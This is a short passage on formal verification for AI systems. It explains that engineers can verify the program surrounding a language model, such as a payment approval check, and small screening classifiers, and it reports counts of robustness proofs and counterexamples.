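Nobody can yet verify the decisions of a large language model in this way. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million weights, far fewer than a large language model, and no formula defines a good answer. Engineers can verify the ordinary program around the model, for example that it never makes a payment without a person's approval. They let the model propose anything, as AJPF lets the environment supply any percept, and check that the program blocks what it should. They can also verify small text classifiers that could screen messages before they reach a larger model. Ladner and colleagues describe two, one for questions about whether a chatbot is human and one for medical queries. Each classifier receives a sentence as 30 numbers and should give the same answer for every point in a box that contains several rewordings of the sentence.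 The leading tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box.
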